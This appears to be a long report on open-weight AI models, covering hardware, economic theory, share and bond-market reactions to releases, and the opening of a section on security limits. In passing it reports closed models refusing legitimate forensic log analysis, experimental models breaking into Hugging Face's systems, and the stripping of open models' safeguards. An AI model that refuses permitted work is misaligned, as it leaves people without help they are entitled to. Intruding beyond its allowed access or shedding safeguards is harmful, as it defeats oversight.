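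### Models on one consumer chip

Much smaller models run on hardware that individuals can buy. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming chip that cost less than $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In Epoch's data, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from late July 2025 scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1, released a little under eight months earlier, had scored 52.

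Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. By late November 2026, it had not published a newer estimate for consumer hardware. The closest update is Mozilla's comparison from September 2026. The best model for a single chip scored 23 points below the overall leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single server scored 10 points below. Epoch's old data can't be used to convert the 23-point gap into months of lag, because a "single chip" can be a data-centre chip much larger than consumer hardware, and Artificial Analysis has revised the index since 2025.

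Small models need much less memory than K3. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. CodeSOTA's *Local AI model fit for RTX 5090 32GB* (2026) suggests trying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, one-eightieth as many as K3. At 6 bits each, they take 26.3 gigabytes. That leaves nearly 6 gigabytes for working memory, which may be too little for long documents.

For many tasks, being a year behind the frontier may not matter. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes an app-building platform, told Gillin (2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*) that firms using frontier models for routine work are "chartering a jet to cross the street". Dheeraj Pandey of the software company DevRev said that open and frontier models performed almost equally well on DevRev's tests of business tasks. Both run companies whose products use AI models, so they benefit directly from cheap models.

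Saving money is rarely a good reason to buy the chip, however. At Menlo's average open-model price, $2,500 buys about 19 billion tokens from a hosted service, or more than 50 million a day for a year. The main reasons to run a small model privately are confidentiality, offline use and control.

### Four kinds of access

Low cost, private use, the ability to modify a model and independence from its supplier are separate benefits, and a model can offer one without the others.

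The cheap service is the easiest to obtain because it requires only an account, and some closed models provide it too. Its price can rise, however. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla identifies as the first such increase for open models. Public weights limit the effect of such increases, because other hosts can undercut the developer if the licence allows. But a low price is little help to the te reo Māori broadcaster, since companies have little reason to build a good service for such a small market.

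Private use keeps the data on machines the user controls. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the handset, without the phone signal that any hosted service would need. Small businesses usually run models privately to keep their data confidential. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested four open models on Nvidia's gaming chips for such firms, on the grounds that cloud services raise privacy concerns and data-centre chips are too expensive. The largest of the four had 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of K3's size.

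The 70-billion-parameter version of Switzerland's Apertus takes 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which is slightly too much for the gaming chip but would fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. A Swiss hospital could therefore use the national model while keeping patient records in its own building, as long as it accepted a model well behind the frontier.

Few companies yet modify models themselves. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Menlo found that the share of AI developers who train models further rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and that 91% of those who did relied on outside partners. For example, the coding company Cursor built on a Chinese open model and used Fireworks' computers to run it during reinforcement learning.

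How much a user can modify also depends on what the developer publishes. A K3 user can adjust the finished weights. Apertus comes with its training data and code, so a research group with enough computing power could remove a source it distrusts and retrain the model. Under the Māori broadcaster's licence, the communities that supplied the recordings decide who may build on them.

Independence matters most when a supplier withdraws, changes its terms or refuses a request. After OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face urgently needed to reconstruct the attack and wanted to use AI to do it. It already had access to leading closed models, but according to the World Economic Forum article, they refused to analyse the logs because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

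Some buyers evidently care about this kind of control. Mozilla cites SlashData's finding that 31% of buyers prioritise licensing terms and 26% prioritise ownership. Mozilla also counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads. Open weights help in those countries because a domestic provider can run a foreign model without sending data abroad.

A company that switches from Claude to Kimi depends less on its new Chinese supplier, Moonshot AI, than it did on its American one, but it still relies on Moonshot for future versions. In the VentureBeat survey, most organisations running open-weight models could not say whether any of those models came from a Chinese lab, so many companies may not know which suppliers they depend on.

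Switzerland has gone further with Apertus, though it still has to buy chips from abroad. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run open models, now also owns Hugging Face, the usual place to download them. Gillin reports that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for the company in September 2026.

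## Economic theory: why companies give models away

Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models for free and earns its money from the chips that run them. Economists explain most open releases in a similar way, arguing that a developer gives up revenue from access to a model because it expects to earn more from another product or earn more later. They disagree about which of these gains matters most and whether free models will eventually eliminate the closed labs' profits.

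### Revenue now or faster progress

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, considers a company that has just trained a model better than any open one. It can sell access for a while, or publish the model at once so that outsiders help improve it. Publishing is the better choice if the company has many products of its own that would benefit. A small company with few such products prefers the revenue from selling access. A company that owned nearly every possible application would gain little from outsiders, because its own resources would far exceed theirs. Companies in between are therefore the most likely to publish. Language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications, which puts them in this middle group. Meta in 2023 and 2024 fits the description well.

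Habibi's data on past releases support the theory. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for every 10 points by which it beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. Large technology companies were more likely to publish than other businesses. The paper appeared two days after DeepSeek released R1, so it misses most of the Chinese start-ups' releases. These companies own few applications and still publish their flagship models, which the theory does not predict. Showing off technical skill, a motive suggested by older research on open-source software, may explain their releases better.

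### A game with two periods

A developer that opens its model may also help its competitors. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; last revised November 2026) studies this trade-off as a game between two developers and an application maker.

1. In the first period, only the original developer has a model. It sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be.
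2. The application maker decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which people use more.
3. In the second period, a rival developer offers an equally capable model at the low fee.
4. The application maker chooses the more profitable of the two models and adapts it.

Openness means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as downloadable weights, documentation, tools and generous licence terms. The application maker's costs are:

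first period: cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

second period, staying: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

second period, switching: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)]

Q is the effort in each period, η is openness and c sets the overall level of cost. The learning strength, k, is the degree to which experience with one family of models makes its next version cheaper to adapt. In the second period both developers open fully, since they have no later competition to fear, and both charge the low fee. The application maker therefore stays with the original developer if:

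kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Openness in the first period raises both sides of this condition. It encourages the application maker to do more adaptation, which builds experience that is useful only with the original developer's models. But the application maker can also reuse the published tools and configurations with the rival's model.

The developer chooses among three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts losing the customer. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to retain the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the application maker gains enough experience to stay even if the model is fairly open. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, in which full openness is 1.5.

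| Learning strength (k) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the developer would have to give up too much first-period revenue to keep the customer. Once k passes about 0.19, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and the developer cuts openness sharply. Above about 0.24, it lowers its fee and becomes more open again. A fully open developer may therefore expect to lose its customers anyway.

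The game assumes that both AI models are equally capable and that nobody spends money on research, so it cannot explain why a lab with a clear lead stays closed. It also assumes that the developer controls the price of using its model, however open the model is. Under DeepSeek's MIT licence, other hosts could undercut the high fee that Harvest depends on. Moonshot AI's licence for K3, with its $20 million rule, comes closer to meeting this assumption.

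### Transparency rules and subsidies

A law requiring full openness would change nothing under Harvest. Xu and colleagues find that if the developer would otherwise choose Defend, the law would raise total welfare, meaning all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

Under Dominate, the law can do harm. The developer charges a low fee because it expects to keep the customer. Full openness makes that impossible, so the developer switches to Harvest and charges the high fee. If k is 0.26 in the example above, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, despite the greater openness. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by only 8.4 in the second, when the rival's model is easier to adapt.

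Xu and colleagues call such a net loss an "openness trap". In this example it occurs only if k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the game allows, so it is a weak argument against transparency rules in general. The trap can also disappear if the application maker can use some of its experience with the rival's model.

In practice, the EU AI Act requires less than full openness. Developers must give some documents only to authorities or to companies that build on their models, which helps rivals less than publication would. The act also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the developer earns money from them, according to *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025).

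Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Suppose the government pays 0.5 towards each unit of the application maker's use, and the developer's fee can be 0.8 or 2.5. The extra use makes the high fee more attractive, and the developer may move from Dominate to Defend. The application maker then pays 2.0 per unit after the subsidy, instead of the 0.8 it paid before, for a less open model. Welfare falls even before counting the cost to taxpayers. If the subsidy instead moves the developer from Defend to Harvest, both developers, the application maker and the users all gain, although these gains may be smaller than the public cost.

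### An estimate of what openness is worth

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure model developers' incentives from their actual choices. They studied 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They measured adoption by the number of developers building on each model on Hugging Face each month. They scored openness by averaging marks for weights, licence, training data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference.

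In their theory, a developer becomes more open until the cost of a little more openness equals its total benefit:

cost now = benefit now + expected future benefit

The main drawback of giving a model away is that competitors can imitate it. The immediate benefit is that more people adopt it, and some may buy other services. Adopters also produce data, fine-tuning methods and bug reports that can improve the developer's next model, which then attracts more adopters. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more adopters are associated with a next model that scores about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

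They found that immediate benefits covered less than half the immediate cost and concluded that developers were counting on future gains. Of the four companies with separate estimates, only Alibaba had a statistically clear immediate benefit, which makes sense for a company with a cloud business.

The exact fraction deserves little weight, because nobody can observe the cost of openness. Jamison and Yu inferred it by assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 to the developer and that developers ignored the future. When they used the resulting costs to estimate an adopter's immediate value, they got 0.03, about 80 times less than they had assumed. Other starting values produced similar mismatches, although a future benefit was still needed. Their method also treats whatever immediate benefits can't explain as future gains, so a developer seeking prestige or government approval could look just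 like one investing in its next model.

All 95 models have public weights, so the study compares degrees of openness among open-weight models and provides little evidence about why a company publishes weights at all. The scoring is also debatable. R1 gets only half marks for its licence, even though the MIT licence it was released under should earn full marks by the study's own rules.

### Making a neighbouring product cheap

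Alibaba may have a more familiar reason to give models away, because it sells cloud services. When customers need two products together, a company that sells one gains if the other becomes cheaper.

Suppose a cloud company charges $1 for the computing needed to process a million tokens, and supplying it costs $0.60. An independent developer charges another $1 for the use of its model. At a total price of $2 per million tokens, customers buy 100 million units of a million tokens each, so the cloud company makes a profit of $40 million. It then spends $50 million training an equally good model and gives it away, which cuts the total price to $1. If customers buy three times as much, the company's profit from computing rises to $120 million. After subtracting the cost of the model, it is $30 million better off than before.

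The result depends on how much use grows and who supplies the computing. At the short-run price elasticity of 1.1 used earlier, use would grow only 2.14-fold, and the extra $46 million would not cover the cost of the model. If use tripled but competitors supplied half of the additional computing, the company would gain only $40 million, which would not cover the cost either.

The strategy therefore suits companies with a large share of the neighbouring market, such as Nvidia in chips. A smaller cloud company may do better to wait for someone else to publish a model. Amazon Web Services set a precedent in ordinary software when, as Taboga notes, it built a business around open-source programs it did not own.

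### The argument that models will become a commodity

If enough companies publish good models for these reasons, closed labs may find it hard to charge for theirs. The full argument has five premises, and several writers have made parts of it.

1. Followers can build nearly equivalent models for much less money. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites R1's reported training cost of under $6 million, and argues that frontier labs have little advantage in training data because most of it comes from the public internet.
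2. Most customers don't need the best model. According to Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, open models only have to be good enough.
3. Customers can switch easily. The blog post *AI Models Are the New Rebar* puts the work at two lines of code and compares AI with the airline industry, whose net profit margin averaged 0.8% between 1945 and 2000.
4. Competition among hosts drives the price of an open model towards the cost of running it.
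5. Closed labs must then lower their own prices, even for customers who never leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese services in this way since early 2025.

If all this is true, closed labs will eventually be unable to recover what they spend on training.

The R1 figure overstates the evidence that imitation is cheap, because it covers only a final training run. The small total budgets of the leading open developers are better evidence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also accepts that a lab can gain an advantage from private data about how customers use its models.

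Whether a model is good enough depends on the cost of failure. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the price per token says almost nothing about the cost of a task, because failed attempts matter more. If a customer checks each attempt and repeats the failures, the average cost is:

cost per completed task = (model cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose a closed model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open one costs $0.10 and succeeds 60% of the time. If an employee has to check each attempt at a cost of $5, a completed task costs $6.67 with the closed model and $8.50 with the open one. If software can check the work for free, those costs fall to $1.11 and $0.17. Open models are therefore a greater threat to closed labs in work that is easy to check.

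Switching can also take far more than two lines of code if a company has given a coding agent access to its systems, connected it to other software and written tests for one model's behavior. Large savings can still justify the effort. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed developers cut prices after each major open release. Prices were already falling, so the timing alone does not prove that open models caused the cuts. The study also found 200-fold price differences between models from a single company, about ten times what differences in cost could explain. No seller of a true commodity could charge such a premium. Open models probably limit the prices of a lab's older and weaker models much more than the price of its best one.

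### What companies sell around the model

Closed labs can also earn money from complementary assets, the things a company sells alongside a model, such as apps, software tools, computing capacity, support and contracts. Taboga argues that publishing weights gives customers none of these. Within days of launching K3, for example, Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A bank or hospital may also need a supplier it can hold liable, and downloading a model's weights does not give it one.

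In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) cites economist David Teece's 1986 argument that whoever controls manufacturing or distribution may capture the profits from someone else's invention. This is a good reply to the claim that all profits will disappear, but some labs are better protected than others. Google has its own chips, cloud service and search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on other companies for computing and distribution, so those companies could end up with much of the profit.

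### The comparison with Linux and databases

Both sides of the debate cite the history of open-source software. Lorica notes that the free operating system Linux displaced the commercial Solaris and that open-source databases challenged Oracle's, and expects something similar in AI. Taboga argues that free software mostly moved profits elsewhere. For instance, free web servers helped the commercial internet grow, which increased demand for paid databases and cloud computing. Microsoft went from opposing Linux to supporting it on its own cloud.

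Both accounts can be right. The software industry prospered, but Sun Microsystems, which made Solaris, did not survive as an independent company. Oracle bought it in 2010 and acquired the open-source database MySQL in the same deal.

AI models differ from open-source software in ways that weaken the comparison. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that programmers can contribute to open-source projects with ordinary computers, whereas training a large model takes thousands of chips. Jamison and Yu add that Linux contributors improve the shared program, while people who adapt an AI model mostly help its developer improve the next one. Others can continue from the same code if a company stops supporting Linux, but few could afford to train a successor to Qwen if Alibaba stopped publishing it.

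Lorica concedes that open models could get most of the use and closed models most of the profit, as happened with Android and Apple's iOS in smartphones.

### Two markets that grow separately

Lambert forecasts a similar outcome in Interconnects, except that he expects open models to create more value in total. He thinks people who rely on coding agents will always pay for the best one, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google would then form an oligopoly similar to today's cloud market. Companies with narrower needs would choose an open model that does a particular job well enough and keep it, because setting up a replacement is expensive. Prices in this second market would stay close to cost, and many companies would share the revenue.

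Vercel's records partly fit the forecast, since Anthropic kept its share of spending as open models spread. But DeepSeek took business from Google there, which suggests that the two markets overlap. A closed lab that depends on routine work could therefore lose customers even while the market for the best models grows. Lambert's claim about total value is a prediction for the next five to ten years, so it cannot be tested with current revenue figures.

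### The leader's incentive to invest

A free model could discourage the leading labs from investing by taking away their revenue, or encourage them to improve faster in order to stay ahead. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, provide a simple way to compare these effects. In their theory, a follower distils the leader's model and sells the result, and customers differ in how much they care about quality:

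customer's benefit = s × quality − price

Here s is the customer's sensitivity to quality. Distillation can reduce the leader's earnings while giving customers a better choice of models. Large enough penalties would stop distillation but also leave the leader free to charge monopoly prices. The leader could instead distil its own model and sell a cheaper version, which preserves some competition.

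Sen and colleagues hold the leader's quality fixed, so they do not study investment directly. But suppose that customers' sensitivities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the follower's model is free and that running either model costs nothing. The most the leader can then earn per potential customer is:

without the free model: leader's quality / 4

with the free model: (leader's quality − follower's quality) / 4

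If the leader's quality is 10 and the follower's is 8, the free model cuts the leader's earnings from 2.5 to 0.5. But the reward for raising quality from 10 to 11 is 0.25 with or without the free model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) similarly finds that open-weight models change customers' alternatives but not the level of investment in safety.

This depends on the follower's quality staying the same. If the follower copies 80% of the leader's improvement, its quality rises to 8.8 and the leader gains only 0.05. Fast imitation therefore weakens the leader's incentive to improve. But if the leader stays at 10 while the follower advances to 9 by its own efforts, the leader's earnings halve, which gives it a strong reason to keep improving. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the term "Red Queen Effect" to describe how even a leading model quickly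 loses economic value if its developer fails to keep pace with the frontier.

Open releases may also help other developers contribute to progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) found about 2.3 times as many record-breaking results when participants could see the best existing solutions as when they could not. However, many of these records may have been small improvements, and the count does not show who would pay for an expensive new approach.

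The loss of revenue matters most for such large projects. Suppose developing a model of quality 10 from scratch costs 1 per potential customer. With no free rival, a lab would earn revenue of 2.5 per potential customer and go ahead. If it expected a free model of quality 8, it would earn only 0.5 and would not go ahead unless investors expected its lead to grow or its other products to make up the difference.

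## Financial-market studies: how investors reacted to new releases

If free models cut into closed labs' profits, investors have a reason to sell shares in those labs' owners and suppliers when a strong open model appears. Economists have looked for such reactions in share prices and bond yields. The American stock market fell by the same amount around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies had the largest losses. Long-term US bond yields tended to rise around releases of open models and fall around releases of closed ones, and nobody has yet established why.

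### How an event study works

An event study compares a price change around an event with the change that would probably have happened anyway. For a share, the usual measure is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest estimate of the expected return is the market's return over the same days. Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between the close of trading on 24 January 2025 and the close on 27 January, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. By this measure, Nvidia's abnormal return was −15.5%. More careful estimates account for some shares usually moving more than the market.

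A study can attribute an abnormal return to a release only if three conditions hold. The release must have contained information investors did not expect, because prices already reflect what they expect. No other important news can have arrived in the same days, unless the study covers enough events for unrelated news to average out. The release date also must not depend on market conditions, as it would if companies waited for a calm week. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

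### R1 and K3

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared price changes around the two releases. The first window starts four days after R1's release on 20 January, because prices moved only once adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. The reaction to K3's release on 16 July 2026 was almost immediate. The table gives some of the percentage changes, not adjusted for overall market movements.

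| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Z.ai | No listed shares | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | No listed shares | −17.1 |

Nusca (2025) reports in *DeepSeek* that Nvidia lost more market value on 27 January 2025 than any company in US history had lost in one day. In July 2026, Nvidia fell less than the chip index, and two Chinese developers of open models had the heaviest losses.

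Taboga attributes the difference to what each model cost at launch. Prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The last column gives the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a figure Taboga reports only for the 2026 models.

| Comparison | Model | Input | Output | Cost of test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | |
| | OpenAI o1-preview | 15.00 | 60.00 | |
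| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.00 | 15.00 | |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 | $2,437 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | $5,631 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | $3,443 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 1.40 | 4.40 | $712 |
| | Grok 4.5 | 2.00 | 6.00 | $640 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much per token as o1-preview. That price and DeepSeek's low reported training cost suggested that the industry might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but K3 used so many of them that running the whole test suite was only 29% cheaper. K3 was also less than half as fast. Taboga therefore interprets R1 as news about the cost of producing AI, and K3 as news that another credible supplier had entered the market at the existing price.

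Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose after Moonshot released its K3 model. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that shares in SMIC, a Shanghai-listed chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 5.4% as investors expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on infrastructure.

This explanation fits Z.ai less well, because its GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much as K3 to run through the test suite. Customers who had chosen GLM-5.2 for its price had little reason to switch. Investors may have cared more that GLM-5.2 was no longer the highest-scoring open model.

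### Why Z.ai fell so far

Z.ai also had its own problems. 张 (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, argues that K3 only triggered the fall, and that investors had valued Z.ai for its rapid sales growth and because few AI developers were listed. By the end of June, Z.ai had spent over 93% of the money raised in its January flotation. On 13 July it completed a sale of new shares at HK$1,588 each, raising about HK$31 billion that it expected to spend by the end of 2027. Four days later the shares closed at HK$1,107 (TechWeb, *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%*, 2026), 30% below the sale price.

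The size of the fall also depends heavily on the window. K3 came out in the early hours of 17 July in China, and Z.ai's shares fell 28.5% that day. Taboga's figure of 35.1% starts from the close on 15 July, which implies that the shares lost about 9% on 16 July, before the release. They fell another 19.6% on 20 July, after Taboga's window ended. The loss is therefore 28% for 17 July alone, 35% for 16 and 17 July together, and 48% for all three trading days.

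Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax had listed shares in January 2025, so the table cannot show whether R1 would have hurt them too. The two episodes may differ partly because new companies went public in between.

Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open models, hardly fell after K3. Taboga takes this as a sign that their other businesses protect them, in line with the theory of complementary assets. But simple dilution would also produce small losses. If an AI lab made up 5% of a conglomerate's value and lost 35% of its worth, the conglomerate's shares would fall by less than 2%.

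Evidence on the closed labs is weaker still, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares. Taboga uses futures on their eventual share prices, which trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. These futures fell 5.0% for OpenAI and 1.8% for Anthropic, but few people trade them, so a handful of orders can move the price. An analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews said estimates of the two companies' value had fallen by $314 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the futures prices, because a fall of 5% or less would amount to $314 billion only if the companies had been worth over $6 trillion together.

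Both windows fell in an earnings season, and the July one also overlapped with a wider sell-off in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the models' effects could have been larger than the observed falls, since good news elsewhere could have hidden part of a reaction. Two events are too few for these other influences to average out. The comparison is a plausible account of what investors were thinking, especially about Nvidia, but Taboga does not present it as proof that the models caused the falls.

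### Bond yields around 47 releases

Studying many releases together reduces the influence of unrelated news around any one of them. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this with US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. A bond's yield is the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond until repayment, and it falls when the bond's price rises. Economists measure yield changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

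Bonds are useful here because their payments do not depend on any AI company's profits. If investors expect AI to make people much richer, they have less reason to save for the future, so interest rates should rise. A greater fear of catastrophe should also raise rates, because saving is pointless if nobody survives to spend the money.

The latest version of the study, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released models. Yields fell around those dates, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The flagship models in this sample were all closed.

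Björkegren extended an earlier version, whose only open models were DeepSeek's, by adding open models from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI. The extended version covers 23 open and 24 closed releases up to August 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points for the median closed release and rose by roughly ten for the median open one. When open and closed releases were pooled, the change was close to zero.

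The windows often overlap, so Björkegren also used a regression, which estimates several influences on the same day together:

daily change in yield = trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + other news

"Nearby" means within 15 trading days. The regression estimates an average effect for each day of the window, separately for open and closed models, and totals the daily effects. By the end of the window, 30-year yields were 12.8 basis points above trend for open releases and 17.6 below it for closed ones. A gap of about 30 basis points would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the rise around open releases is of borderline statistical significance by itself and becomes hard to distinguish from the trend in several checks.

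Open models also tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese. Björkegren split the releases by benchmark score, distance from the frontier and, among open models, country of origin. None of these splits explained the yields as consistently as openness did, but each group had so few releases that the regression could easily miss a real difference.

### Possible explanations

Taken at face value, the theory about saving implies that open releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of catastrophe, and that closed releases made them expect slower growth or a smaller chance of catastrophe. It would be odd for similar technology to have opposite effects on growth. The gap is also only 15 to 18 basis points for inflation-protected bonds, so much of the movement in ordinary yields seems to reflect expected inflation rather than growth.

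Another possible explanation is increased borrowing. Large technology companies can pay for much of their AI investment themselves, but an open model lets many other companies adapt AI or build their own computing clusters, and some of them would need loans. More borrowing would push yields up, although neither bond study measures whether borrowing increased.

Yields could also depend on who gains from AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss theories in which the profits go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of the money and buy safe bonds, driving yields down. If investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, this effect would be weaker for open releases. This explanation is the most directly relevant to the concentration of capability, but the bond data cannot distinguish it from the others.

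Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields could fall for a different reason, which is that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending and so makes government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. If so, a fall in yields around closed releases could reflect good news about AI. But the same reasoning would apply to an open model that raised growth, so it cannot explain why yields rose around open releases. Andrews and Farboodi also found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against a US government default.

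### Reasons to doubt the bond results

Björkegren's 47 windows each cover 31 trading days in a period of only about 700, so an average day falls within about two windows. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and its closed GPT-5 two days later, so their windows share 29 of 31 days. The regression can separate the two releases' effects on yields only by assuming that effects add up and that every release of the same kind has the same average effect. The sample therefore contains much less information than 47 separate experiments would.

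The totals are also implausibly large. At 17.6 basis points each, the 24 closed releases would have lowered the 30-year yield by 4.2 percentage points relative to trend, and the 23 open releases would have raised it by 2.9 points. Long-term yields averaged only around 4.25%, so some of the estimated effect almost certainly came from other news or was temporary.

About two-thirds of the fall in yields around closed releases had happened by the day before the release. Leaks could explain this, since outside testers often receive models early, but so could unrelated events that pushed yields down in those weeks.

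To test whether the result could be a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and checked how often they produced equally large changes. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result was still statistically significant with a window of 15 trading days on each side, but not with 30.

This test assumes that release dates are random within each year, but labs watch each other's releases. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3. A second test avoids the assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the whole yield series backwards and forwards. It gave weaker results, partly because it needs so much data from after each release that the researchers had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

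Andrews and Farboodi later added 14 Meta and DeepSeek releases to their sample. They still found that yields fell around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner, though with less statistical significance. They did not estimate open and closed releases separately, so their finding is not an independent check on Björkegren's main result. That result needs a test on releases after August 2025, including the Chinese flagships that Björkegren left out.

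### What market reactions add to sales records

Investors can react to a new model within days, whereas customers may take months to change what they buy. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that after DeepSeek's release, US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to companies with low exposure. The gain was greater for companies that were short of funding or had confidential information to protect. Investors apparently expected these companies to benefit from a cheap model they could run privately, a benefit that OpenRouter's token counts do not measure.

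*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also found that shares sensitive to AI use did better than others around major releases, but it groups DeepSeek and Meta with the closed frontier labs, so it provides little evidence about the effect of openness.

The R1 sell-off was not typical of how investors reacted to new releases. Björkegren found some signs that American technology shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were imprecise, however, and for the S&P 500 the difference largely disappeared in the full sample.

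Share prices also reflect expectations, which can be wrong. Nvidia's revenue, for example, kept growing after R1. Customers on Vercel's gateway were spending more on GLM-5.2 in the month when Z.ai's shares collapsed. One month of sales is too little to judge what a company will earn over many years, but it shows that K3 had not yet driven those customers away.

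## Security tests and government assessments: the case for and against limits on open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including criminals and foreign intelligence services. By late 2026, security agencies had good evidence that attackers were using such models, mostly to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The United States, the European Union and China all still let developers publish weights. American politicians also worried about Chinese models for reasons that had little to do with openness.

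### The argument for limits

The argument for limiting releases has three premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.
2. Users can remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.
3. Open models reach a dangerous level of ability within months of the first closed models to do so.

If all three are true, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone, permanently and without safeguards. Britain's AISI therefore warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" (quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

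Few people dispute that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have copies. Meta could not recall LLaMA in 2023, even though it had given the model only to approved researchers. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can suspend a customer, quickly tighten its filters or withdraw the model altogether.

Opponents of limits reply that people misuse closed models too. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners had used AI for all 14 types of tactic in a standard catalogue of attacks, from reconnaissance to damage. But Anthropic could at least detect these users and ban them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the company sees only misuse of its own models and that skilled attackers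 may choose open ones to avoid monitoring. Counts of known cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open models.

### How well safeguards hold

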